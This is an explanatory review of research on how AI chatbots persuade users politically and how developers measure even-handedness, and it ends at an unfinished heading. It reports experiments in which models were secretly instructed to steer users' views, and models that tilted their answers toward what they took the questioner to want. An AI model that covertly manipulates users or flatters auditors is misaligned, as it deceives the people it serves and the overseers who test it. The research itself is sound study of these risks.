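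The researchers varied the model, its instructions and its training to find out what made it persuasive. Giving the model personal information about the user increased the shift in opinion by less than half a point. Telling it to supply facts and evidence worked better than telling it to use stories or appeal to the person's moral values. A campaign that combined the most effective methods could shift opinions by an estimated 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who disagreed.

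Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. When instructed to supply information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to explain the persuasiveness. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one of Meta's Llama models to make things up, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. A developer that eliminated false claims would therefore probably not make its model much less persuasive.

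The paper's third experiment included two versions of GPT-4o that were the same size and differed only in OpenAI's later training. The newer version moved people's views 3.5 points further, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. OpenAI presumably didn't intend the update to change people's views on British politics. A company can make its model more persuasive by accident, and it won't find out unless it tests each release.

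Researchers disagree about whether a conversation persuades people more than a single message. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. That difference is only about 3 points, which an experiment with tens of thousands of participants can detect much more reliably than a smaller experiment can.

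Commercial models also differ in how persuasive they are. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI by telling them to argue against a higher minimum wage or for letting illegal immigrants pay lower in-state college tuition. Anthropic's models tended to be the most persuasive, though this doesn't mean Claude pushes people who ask it a neutral question. The result gives Anthropic a particular reason to watch what its business customers do with its models. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that political campaigns were already experimenting with AI text messages before the 2026 midterm elections, sometimes to persuade voters.

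### Early experiments on unintended influence

Before 2025, researchers usually studied unintended influence by giving a model a bias without telling the participants. This imitates a bias that a developer has overlooked, although the artificial one is often stronger than any in a commercial product.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, whose suggestions favoured one side. These participants were more likely to argue for that side, and in a survey afterwards their own opinions had also moved towards it. Someone who asks a model to help write a letter about immigration might be influenced in the same way without asking for its opinion. Other experiments on suggested text have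 found no such effect, so the evidence is mixed.

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against. They showed one of these answers to each of 767 Americans, then asked for their own judgement of such a case. People tended to follow the answer they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, yet about 80% said they would have reached the same judgement without it. Because the advice was inconsistent, at least some of these people were following arguments that ChatGPT would have contradicted in another conversation. The experiment suggests that people can underestimate a chatbot's influence. It is weaker evidence that current chatbots change deeply held moral beliefs, because the dilemma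 was hypothetical and the model was an early one.

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Democrats and Republicans use a version of GPT-3.5 with hidden instructions that gave it a liberal bias, a conservative bias or neither. In one task, participants used the model to learn about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. In the other, they played a mayor dividing a city budget. Democrats who consulted the conservative model moved 5.7% of the budget out of education and added 5.5% to services for veterans. Republicans who consulted the liberal model moved 6.6% out of public safety. Participants who recognised the bias were influenced just as much.

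Even the model without a hidden bias moved members of both parties towards the liberal side on subjects that liberals usually support. Perhaps it had a slant that the researchers hadn't noticed, or perhaps people who knew nothing about multifamily housing liked what they learned. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, and in general a change of opinion alone doesn't prove that a model is biased.

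*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) came closer to ordinary use by giving the models no hidden instructions and not telling them to persuade anyone. Before Joe Biden withdrew from the 2024 presidential race, 695 registered voters each had five exchanges about Biden's and Trump's policies with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4. Participants divided 100 points between the candidates before and after, and Biden's average rose from 50.8 to 52.4. Depending on the model, his gain was 1.5 to 2.3 points larger than among 240 people who wrote down their thoughts instead of chatting.

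The paper also reports that Biden's lead among participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The researchers counted everyone who gave Biden more than 50 points as a Biden voter, so an undecided person who went from 50 to 51 counted as a whole new vote. This makes the effect look larger than the 1.6-point average change.

All three models favoured Biden in these conversations, but the slant doesn't fully explain the shift. Llama 3 favoured him most, yet it moved Trump supporters less than Claude 3 or GPT-4 did. Some Trump supporters reacted against obvious bias and became firmer in their support. Potter and colleagues say they can't identify which features of the conversations changed people's minds.

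### When nobody steers the model

A later and larger experiment found no unintended influence. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) identified the models that leaned furthest left and right on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. They then gave 1,523 Americans a policy proposal on each subject and randomly assigned them to different conditions. Some participants discussed the proposal for three minutes with one of those models, which was told only to stay on the subject and behave naturally. Others talked to the same models, instructed to argue for one side. The rest talked to a model told to present both sides, or had no conversation.

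A model shifted opinions by 10.6 percentage points more when researchers told it to argue than when they let it behave naturally. When the models behaved naturally, their estimated effect was −0.2 points, meaning that people moved very slightly away from the model's measured position. Talking to the balanced model had no detectable effect either. A model's slant on a political questionnaire is therefore a poor guide to how much it will change users' opinions.

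This doesn't prove that ordinary answers have no effect. Aldahoul and colleagues report an uncertainty range of 0.82 to 1.17 in odds ratios, where 1 means no effect. They report elsewhere that an odds ratio of 1.48 corresponded to 3.5 percentage points. At that rate, the natural conversations could have moved people anywhere from about 1.8 points away from the model's position to 1.4 points towards it. The upper end is close to the smallest effect that Potter and colleagues found, and their experiment was about candidates while this one was about policies, so the two results may not conflict.

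Aldahoul and colleagues recorded opinions immediately after the three minutes, so their study can't show whether people who use the same assistant for years slowly move towards its positions or learn to discount them. But the researchers deliberately chose models with strong leanings on each subject, which should have made an effect easier to find.

### Eight weeks of everyday use

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, let people talk to a chatbot about whatever they liked. They built the chatbot with web search, voice and other familiar features, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After participants had used it normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups.

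For one group, the chatbot secretly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was supposed to do so only when a conversation gave it a natural opening. The second group kept the ordinary chatbot. The third also kept it, but at the end had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely opinions vary. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues also treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in a hypothetical referendum. Secret persuasion changed the referendum result by 1 percentage point, which could easily be due to chance, and the open conversation changed it by 21 points.

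Secret persuasion did so little partly because the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in its group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But people whose earlier conversations offered more openings changed their views no more than the others, despite hearing the argument more than twice as often. A passing remark in a conversation about household bills is probably a weak argument. The sentences naming basic income totaled about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open version.

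Participants rated the secretly persuasive chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company that secretly made its chatbot persuasive would risk losing customers, and outsiders could detect the change by regularly asking it the same questions.

These results are reassuring about a company that inserts its politics into conversations on other subjects, but less so about one that gives slanted answers when people raise a contested question themselves. In an earlier part of the study, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was told either to present social media favourably or to be balanced. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the eight-week campaign, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. Someone who asks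 about immigration and gets a one-sided survey of the arguments is in much the same position as the participants who got the favourable version, though opinions about immigration are probably harder to change.

The study ran from June to October 2026, during the midterm election campaign, but it didn't measure votes. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, and they expect even smaller effects in an important election. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a developer could also train a model to be more persuasive.

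### How far the experiments apply to real life

Most participants in these studies were paid to have conversations that many people would avoid. Payment may not fully explain why they kept talking, since participants in the British experiments could collect their fee after two messages, yet the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. In everyday life, getting people to start such a conversation is harder than keeping them in it. Conversations about elections or voting made up about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, and requests for advice on how to vote made up about 0.01%, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite.

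Those percentages count conversations, so they can understate the share of people who ask about elections. Someone who uses Claude 300 times a year may ask about an election only once. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, published before the midterms, McQue (2026) described millions of Americans turning to AI for election information, and chatbots that recommended candidates or got voting facts wrong. Someone given the wrong polling date could miss their chance to vote even if their opinions didn't change.

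Few of the studies followed participants for long. In the two that checked after a month or more, about a third of the effect remained, which is a lot for one conversation, but most of it had faded. Weekly surveys in the eight-week study found no sign that opinions moved further over time, as they might have if repetition made up for the fading.

Outside experiments, voters also hear from friends, news organisations and the other side's campaign. A voter who hears a good argument from ChatGPT may hear the reply on television the next day. Experiments leave out these other sources, so they probably overstate how much chatbots influence people who follow politics closely. They may be more accurate for a local race that gets little attention, where a chatbot could be a voter's main source.

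### From a measured effect to votes

Suppose that 5 million people will vote in a state, and that one company secretly instructs its chatbot to argue for a candidate called Green whenever users raise the election. The change in Green's lead, in votes, is

$$\Delta = 2\,N\,q\,m\,e\,k$$

The letters stand for the following assumptions:

- $N$ is the number of voters, 5 million.
- $q$ is the share who discuss the election with a chatbot, 13%. This is the share of eligible British voters who sought political information from one around the 2024 election.
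- $m$ is the share of those people who use this company's chatbot, 50%. This number is invented.
- $e$ is the effect of one conversation on vote choice, 2.1 percentage points, from the pro-Harris conversations. It assumes that ordinary users talk for as long as Lin's participants did and respond in the same way.
- $k$ is the share of the effect left on election day, one third. The six-week follow-up measured support for a candidate, and the calculation assumes that votes fade at the same rate.
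- The 2 assumes that every vote Green gains is one the opponent loses, which changes the lead by two. If the new votes came from people who would have stayed at home, the change would be half as large.

The calculation also assumes that people vote as they say they will, that nobody discovers the instruction, and that no other chatbot sways voters in the opposite direction. Of the 5 million voters, 650,000 discuss the election with a chatbot and 325,000 use this one. The conversations persuade 6,825 of them to support Green, and 2,275 still do on election day. Green's lead grows by 4,550 votes, or 0.09 percentage points.

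George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. Very few elections are that close, so 4,550 votes would usually not change who wins. The table shows how the answer depends on the assumptions.

| What changes | Change in Green's lead |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4,550 votes (0.09 points) |
| All the conversations take place just before the vote, so nothing fades | 13,650 votes (0.27 points) |
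| Only 2% of voters discuss the election with a chatbot | 700 votes (0.01 points) |
| Every company's chatbot argues for Green | 9,100 votes (0.18 points) |
| Nobody steers the chatbots, but all of them lean towards Green and $e$ is 1.4 points | About 6,100 votes (0.12 points) |

The last row uses the upper end of the range from Aldahoul and colleagues, and treats a change of opinion on policy as a change of vote. Their central estimate would give Green no gain. The row still shows a risk that one company's scheme doesn't pose. If several developers' models share a slant, even a very weak effect could reach everyone who asks, and auditors would have no dishonest instruction to find.

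The calculation would miss answers that push people in opposite directions. In Timoneda's experiment, GPT-5.5 moved towards each user's own politics on abortion, while Gemma gave nobody a position. If agreement makes liberals more liberal and conservatives more conservative, the two sides might grow further apart while vote totals hardly change. Nobody has yet shown that this happens on a large scale. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) provides limited evidence from 83 people who discussed one subject with a chatbot. Of those whose chatbot always disagreed with them, 59% changed their opinion, compared with 31% for a balanced chatbot and 33% for one that reinforced their existing view. The chatbot that agreed may have protected opinions from challenge more than it changed them, which a developer would not detect by measuring only its model's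 average effect on opinion.

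## Whether even-handedness can be measured, and whether models achieve it

A slant shared by several companies' models could affect an election even if no company intended it, so it matters whether anyone can detect one. Researchers have tried questionnaires, AI graders, surveys of readers and statistical comparisons of texts, and their results often conflict. One reason is that they measure different things. Even-handedness means helping opposing sides equally willingly, with answers of equal depth and quality, while slant is the degree to which an answer favours one side. A model could write equally good speeches for and against legal abortion on request, yet favour one side whenever a user asks what the law should be.

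### Political questionnaires

The easiest method is to give a model a quiz meant for people. The popular Political Compass Test has 62 statements about economics and society. People can agree or disagree, mildly or strongly, but they can't answer "it depends". Their answers place them on a left-right economic scale and a libertarian-authoritarian social scale. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes giving seven chatbots quizzes that place people on a partisan scale. Apart from Grok, the chatbots had not changed much as politics in Washington shifted.

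Forced choices can mislead because a model that would normally survey the arguments has to pick a side. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Paul Röttger and colleagues found that models gave different answers when they could respond freely, and that the answers also changed with the wording of the statement and of the instruction to choose. A quiz score therefore describes a situation that few users are ever in. It can also hide how often a model takes no side. In Timoneda's experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 gave no position of its own in 92% of its answers about abortion.

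A quiz score may also depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models the Political Compass Test, another quiz and 1,540 questions from Pew's opinion polls. With the usual prompts, all six leaned left on all three. On the 500 poll questions that most divided the parties, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 70–77% of the time. When one added sentence identified the person asking as a conservative Republican, the figure fell to 14–43%. When it identified the person as a progressive Democrat, the figure rose only to 85–93%.

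Törnberg and Schimmel think the models were already adapting their answers to a questioner they presumed was progressive. When asked to describe the likely questioner, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of replies. When asked which answer that person wanted to hear, 75% of the time they chose the one Democrats favour. This is weak evidence, because a model that leans left might predict its own answer. But the effect of the conservative introduction is large enough that nobody should treat a quiz score as a fixed property of a model.

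### OpenAI's test and its denominator

OpenAI designed its test around the kinds of questions people type into ChatGPT. It wrote about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, for example, one charged prompt includes a complaint about "racist border militarization" and another includes the claim that the country is being invaded.

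GPT-5 thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, graded the replies for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's political view, beyond disagreeing about facts
- repeating the user's slant in stronger language
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side when several legitimate views exist and the user hasn't asked for only one
- refusing a political question without a valid reason.

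Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.138 for its o3 model and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and says the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. These numbers are hard to interpret on their own, since even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero. The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted prompts and worse on charged ones, especially liberal ones.

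A single score also doesn't show which way a model leans politically. A model that echoed angry conservatives could get the same score as one that volunteered liberal opinions. OpenAI published sample prompts and a simplified version of the grader's instructions, which isn't enough for an outsider to repeat the test.

OpenAI also applied its method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. This figure has the wrong denominator for judging political answers. Most responses concern things like recipes and computer code, where political bias would hardly arise. OpenAI itself attributes the low figure partly to the rarity of politically slanted questions. If bias appears only in political answers, the more useful figure is

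$$\text{share of political answers with bias}=\frac{\text{share of all answers with bias}}{\text{share of all answers that are political}}$$

Zu classed 3.9% of chats as political, using a broad definition. If the same share of ChatGPT's answers were political, at most about 0.26% of those answers could be biased (0.01 ÷ 3.9). But if only 0.1% of answers dealt with contested questions, up to 10% of those could be biased. OpenAI's post doesn't give the share, so readers can't tell which case is closer. The total could also be large, since 0.01% would be 700,000 answers a week if 700 million people each received ten.

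### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's test compares a model's answers to pairs of prompts that make the same request from opposing political perspectives, such as those of Democrats and Republicans on healthcare. The 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics and nine types of task, including persuasive essays, analysis and jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers in each pair had similar depth, engagement and evidence. A pair would get a low score if one side received three detailed paragraphs and the other a few bullet points.

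In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Llama also refused most often, at 9%. The Claude models ran with Anthropic's system prompt, which includes instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and the top-scoring Gemini ran without one. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably affect the results, so some of Claude's lead over GPT-5 may come from the prompt.

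Anthropic used the test again in the system card, or technical report, that it published with Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026. It reports that Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 scored within about one percentage point of one another on even-handedness. Sonnet 5 refused 4.7% of requests, the lowest rate of the three, and mentioned opposing views almost twice as often as Sonnet 4.6. A change to the grading software had slightly altered older models' scores, so differences of a point or two between releases mean little. Anthropic left out Claude Fable 5 because it hadn't retested that model with the new software.

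Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions, so competitors can check the results. But the test covers mainly American politics and only one reply at a time. It also provides little evidence about slant in default answers, since most of the prompts ask for a particular side. Anthropic's scores are good evidence that Claude will give similar help to a conservative and a liberal who each want an essay, but weaker evidence about how it will answer an open question about gun control.

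### Whether one AI model can grade another

Both companies' tests face an obvious objection: AI models were grading other AI models, and sometimes themselves. Anthropic therefore had other models regrade a sample of the pairs. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5's grades on 92% of them, and Claude Opus 4.1 agreed on 94%. Human graders agreed on only 85% in a similar exercise.

The AI graders disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one sounded helpful and neutral but hadn't done what the prompt asked. A grader that does this misses the kind of unequal treatment the test is meant to find, such as when one person asks for an essay supporting gun control and gets it, while another asks for an essay against it and gets a polite paragraph about how complex the subject is.

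High agreement shows that graders are consistent, but they can agree because they make the same mistakes. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models often classified neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. AI graders can therefore make errors that favour one direction, and asking another AI model won't necessarily reveal them. This doesn't show that Anthropic's scores are wrong, because classifying news is a different task from comparing two essays.

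The choice of grader can also change the score substantially. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) used AI judges from three developers to grade the same pairs of political texts. One judge rated 85.9% of the pairs even-handed, and another rated 97.2% even-handed. That 11-point gap is larger than the gap between Gemini and GPT-5 in Anthropic's test. The judges' grades agreed on which topics the models handled least evenly, so their comparisons within one test deserve more trust than any single percentage.

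### What readers notice

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put questions on 30 political topics to 24 models and had 10,007 Americans compare the answers in pairs, without seeing the models' names. Across 180,126 judgements, Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). The agreement matters because, if only Republicans had seen a slant, they might have been reacting to answers they disliked.

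Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that readers saw the most slant in OpenAI's models and the least in Google's, with a fourfold difference between them. Models from xAI, which advertises unbiased answers, were rated the second most slanted. A model made by the Chinese company Alibaba answered that abolishing the death penalty would promote fairness, without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and people rated that answer as left-leaning. Readers saw less slant when the researchers instructed models to be neutral.

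Surveying people about how slanted a model's answers seem doesn't require an AI grader, but it is expensive. Respondents could also rate a refusal as perfectly neutral because it favours nobody, even if it left every reader dissatisfied.

### Maximum equal approval

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, turned Stray's earlier proposal into a formal definition that deals with refusals. For a prompt $x$ and a possible answer $y$, let $s_1(x,y)$ and $s_2(x,y)$ be the average approval on each side of the issue, from 0 to 1. One answer dominates another if at least one side approves of it more and neither side approves of it less. The answers that no other answer dominates form a set called the Pareto frontier, $\mathcal{P}(x)$. The neutral answer, which has maximum equal approval, is the one in that set with the smallest gap between the sides:

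$$y_x^*=\arg\min_{y\in\mathcal{P}(x)}\left|s_1(x,y)-s_2(x,y)\right|$$

Suppose a model could answer "Should abortion be legal?" in only three ways, with these invented approval scores.

| Answer | Supporters of legal abortion | Opponents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues that it should be legal | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Sets out the best arguments on both sides | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Refuses to discuss it | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |

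The refusal has the smallest gap, but it is ruled out because the survey of arguments dominates it: both sides like the survey better. Neither of the remaining answers dominates the other, since supporters prefer the one that takes their side and opponents prefer the survey. The survey has the smaller gap of the two, so it is the neutral answer. A later survey that both sides liked more would replace it.

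The definition puts equality ahead of total approval. Under it, an answer scoring 0.65 with both sides is better than one scoring 0.90 with supporters and 0.64 with opponents. Stray and colleagues justify this because they think the purpose of neutrality is to keep the trust of both sides. They want people to have some widely used models that all sides trust, but they don't ask for every model to be neutral.

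To test the idea, they chose 20 American issues that are mainly about values and collected ten Reddit posts on each, ranging from neutral to highly charged. Five models answered in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer, which gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence about the trade-offs. Each of 7,434 Americans rated four answers on different issues without being told which model had written them. On the rating scale, 0.5 is neutral and 0.75 means agreeing with the statement "I approve of this AI response". The table shows the averages across all 20 issues.

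| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, conservative case | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal case | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

On average, each side's approval of the balanced answer was only 0.06 lower than its approval of an answer arguing its own case. The balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues, and no other type of answer did so on more than 15%. The drop in approval was much larger on some subjects. Conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion, and liberals' fell by 14% on cutting police funding, because some people objected to hearing the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers,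 "There are not two sides of this coin".

Four of the five default answers were more popular with liberals than with conservatives, and GPT-5.4's had the largest gap. Grok's average gap was only 0.01, but both sides liked its answers less than the balanced ones, and it reached the frontier on only 5% of the issues. Its answers were also more popular with liberals on abortion and with conservatives on deportation, and these leanings cancel out in the average.

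Balanced answers lowered satisfaction only slightly, which is encouraging for a company that worries about losing partisan users. But participants saw only one answer on each issue, and they might have been less satisfied with a balanced answer if they had also read one that agreed with them. All the balanced answers came from one model in one short format, so participants may have liked the format as well as the balance.

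### Why tests of the same companies disagree

OpenAI fared worse in the Washington Post's test of June 2026, in which 80% of its model's answers gave only left-leaning arguments. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, put questions from Westwood's study to six models, limited each answer to 30 words, and marked whether it contained a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning argument or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* identifies the OpenAI model as GPT-5.5 and reports that 70% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers, 43% of Claude Opus 4.8's and 40% of Grok 4.3's gave only left-leaning arguments. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually gave both sides and was the only model to offer an argument for using the military to conquer new territory for resources.

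Anthropic objected that the test doesn't reflect how most people use Claude, which usually has more room to add context. The objection is fair, since a 30-word answer mainly shows which argument a model includes when it can't include everything. But Gemini fit both sides into 30 words, so the limit doesn't fully explain the other models' results. OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce the findings.

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, a Swedish study from the same summer, found something quite different. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) asked six models to write speeches, opinion pieces, social media posts and other texts in Swedish about each of 107 policy proposals, most of them from quizzes that match Swedish voters with parties. An AI model classified nearly 150,000 texts by how far they supported or opposed the proposal. When the request didn't specify a side, most of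 the texts from OpenAI's model were neutral or mixed on 77 of the 107 proposals, far more than for any other model.

On average, all six models were closest to the Social Democrats, Sweden's largest party. But the differences between parties were not statistically significant, and the method may have created some of them. Bruinsma and colleagues coded each party's position as −2, −1, 1 or 2, with no zero. A model that always wrote balanced texts would score 0 on everything, so it would be closest to whichever party had the fewest strong opinions. OpenAI's model was not far from scoring this way.

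Grok differed most from the others. It scored 1.22 on a scale from −2 to 2 on whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, while the other models averaged −0.03. It was also more conservative on gender recognition and on several proposals about crime. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) quotes Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, who linked Grok's texts to Elon Musk's stated wish for a model closer to his own views. The classifications still need confirmation, because the planned check by two human coders wasn't complete when the study appeared.

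The table compares the versions and results for two developers.

| Test | What it counted | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pairs of opposing requests that got equal help | GPT-5: 89% | Grok 4: 96% |
| Stray and colleagues | Extra approval from liberals for default answers | GPT-5.4: 0.12 | Grok 4.1: 0.01 |
| Schaul | Short answers with only left-leaning arguments | GPT-5.5: 80% | Grok 4.3: 40% |
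| Bruinsma and colleagues | Proposals on which most texts were neutral | GPT Chat Latest, May 2026: 77 of 107 | Grok 4.3: 9 of 107 |

No two of these tests used an OpenAI model with the same name, so some of the disagreement about OpenAI may come from real differences between versions. Version changes can't explain the different results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which both the Post and the Swedish researchers tested. The Post found it heavily left-leaning, while the Swedish researchers found it wasn't significantly closer to any party than to the others. The two tests differed in task, language and standard of comparison. For example, arguing against the death penalty counts as left-leaning in the United States, but it doesn't separate the parties in the Swedish parliament, because none of them wants to bring it back.

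The wording of the requests also matters. The Swedish study's example of a neutral request is for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which already invites support. None of the models mostly opposed any proposal when asked this way, probably more because of the wording than because of the models' politics.

Two tests of Claude Opus 4.8 show that a model's measured even-handedness can depend on its instructions. Anthropic's test used a system prompt asking for even-handedness, and the model did about as well as Anthropic's other recent models. The Post's test replaced that prompt with instructions about length and style, and 43% of the model's answers were one-sided. Both results can be right, but the Post's is more relevant to businesses that build on Claude without copying Anthropic's instructions, and Anthropic's is more relevant to people who use the Claude app.

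Some headline figures combine political slant with other faults. Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. It found that answers about elections failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection" 90% of the time, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). An answer that cited a poor source but favoured no side would count towards that 90%. News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) adds that Grok's biased answers mainly favoured the right and the other chatbots' favoured the left. The Post had found that even Grok gave wholly left-leaning answers more often than wholly right-leaning ones.

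The evidence is most consistent for American questions in English. Most models' default answers leaned left by the measures of questionnaires, readers' judgements, approval scores and the Post's count, though the size of the lean varied between them. Gemini generally did better than its rivals, and Grok's leanings depended heavily on the subject. Several models can treat opposing requests almost equally, so developers should be able to reduce the slant in their models' default answers.

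### Other countries and languages

Danish researchers also used a voter quiz, from their country's 2022 general election, and were less reassured than the Swedish team. Stephanie Brandl, the lead author, says in the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) that all the most popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties when asked whom to vote for. The chatbots' general leanings were centrist or left of centre. Asking a model which party to vote for is a more direct test than asking it for an essay about a policy, so a model that does well on the Swedish test could still do badly on the Danish one.

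Amayuelas and colleagues tested whether a model's neutral writing leans differently depending on the language of the request. They used 11 models, 16 languages and 14 topics. For every combination, the model wrote ten passages supporting a position, ten opposing it and ten with no side specified. They trained software to distinguish the supporting passages from the opposing ones, then used it to place the neutral passages on a scale between them. They call the average position of the neutral passages the neutral point. This method doesn't need an outside definition of the centre, because it compares each model's neutral writing with its own writing for each side.

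Most of the variation (88%) was between passages by the same model, on the same topic and in the same language, and came largely from how the requests were worded. Language explained about 7% of the total variation, topic about 3% and model about 1.4%. No language was consistently further to one side. Two languages that differed on democracy might agree on healthcare or swap places. A developer therefore can't correct the language differences with one fixed adjustment per language, and testing only in English won't reveal them.

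Some of the language effect may come from translation. The researchers translated each phrase in their prompts only once, using Claude. Replacing one word with a near-synonym in the same language moved the neutral point by 0.163, compared with 0.284 for changing the language and 0.085 for changing the model. A different translation might therefore have noticeably changed the result, although it would have to move the neutral point more than a near-synonym does to account for the whole effect.

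In the same study, an AI judge graded pairs of supporting and opposing texts and found 14.5% of them uneven. All 11 models did worst on gender, immigration and climate change. In the uneven pairs, the models gave more help to the supporting side 11.5 times as often as to the opposing side. On those three topics, the supporting side backed gender policies, migration and environmental policies. Switching to another developer's model would therefore do little for a user who wanted the opposing case.

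Another method, which needs no questions or graders, is to measure how well models predict political parties' own texts. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) reports that, across 37 languages, ten models assigned lower probabilities to the words of far-right and nationalist parties than to those of social-democratic parties. Training the models to follow instructions barely changed this gap, which suggests that it comes from pre-training.

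Lerner and Yvon consider a model fair if it assigns equal probability to texts from all political groups. That standard is questionable, since a party's texts may be hard to predict simply because it publishes little or writes unusually. Still, their measure correlates with translation quality, so a model might translate a nationalist party's leaflet less well than a social-democratic party's.

### Where the midpoint lies

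Every measure of slant needs a reference point, which researchers must choose because it can't be derived from the data. Schaul counted support for a single-payer health system, in which the government pays for most care, as left-leaning. That label is reasonable in the United States, but Swedes of most political persuasions accept tax-funded healthcare. If the reference point were each country's political centre, the same answer would be neutral in Sweden but slanted in the United States. A single worldwide reference point would require someone to decide how much weight to give the opinions of Indians, Nigerians and Americans.

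Public opinion also changes. If a country moved right on immigration, a model that gave the same answers as before would appear to have moved left. Its developer could retrain it to follow the public, but then a successful campaign by one side would change what the model presented as neutral.

Maximum equal approval avoids a national left-right scale by defining the sides separately for each issue. Stray and colleagues found that this matters even within the United States, because opinions on labour unions and the death penalty often don't follow the usual division between liberals and conservatives. But someone still has to choose the question that defines the sides. On abortion, Stray and colleagues divided people by whether they thought it should be legal or illegal in all or most cases. A person who would allow it only in the first three months might not fit well on either side, and might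 dislike an answer that gave only the main arguments for each.

The definition also gives two sides equal weight whatever their size. If 90% of people support a policy and 10% oppose it, an answer has to please both groups equally. This protects minorities with good arguments, but also those with very bad ones. Stray and colleagues say their method could instead make approval proportional to each side's size, which would bring back the problem of letting popularity decide.

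### Whether approval tracks truth

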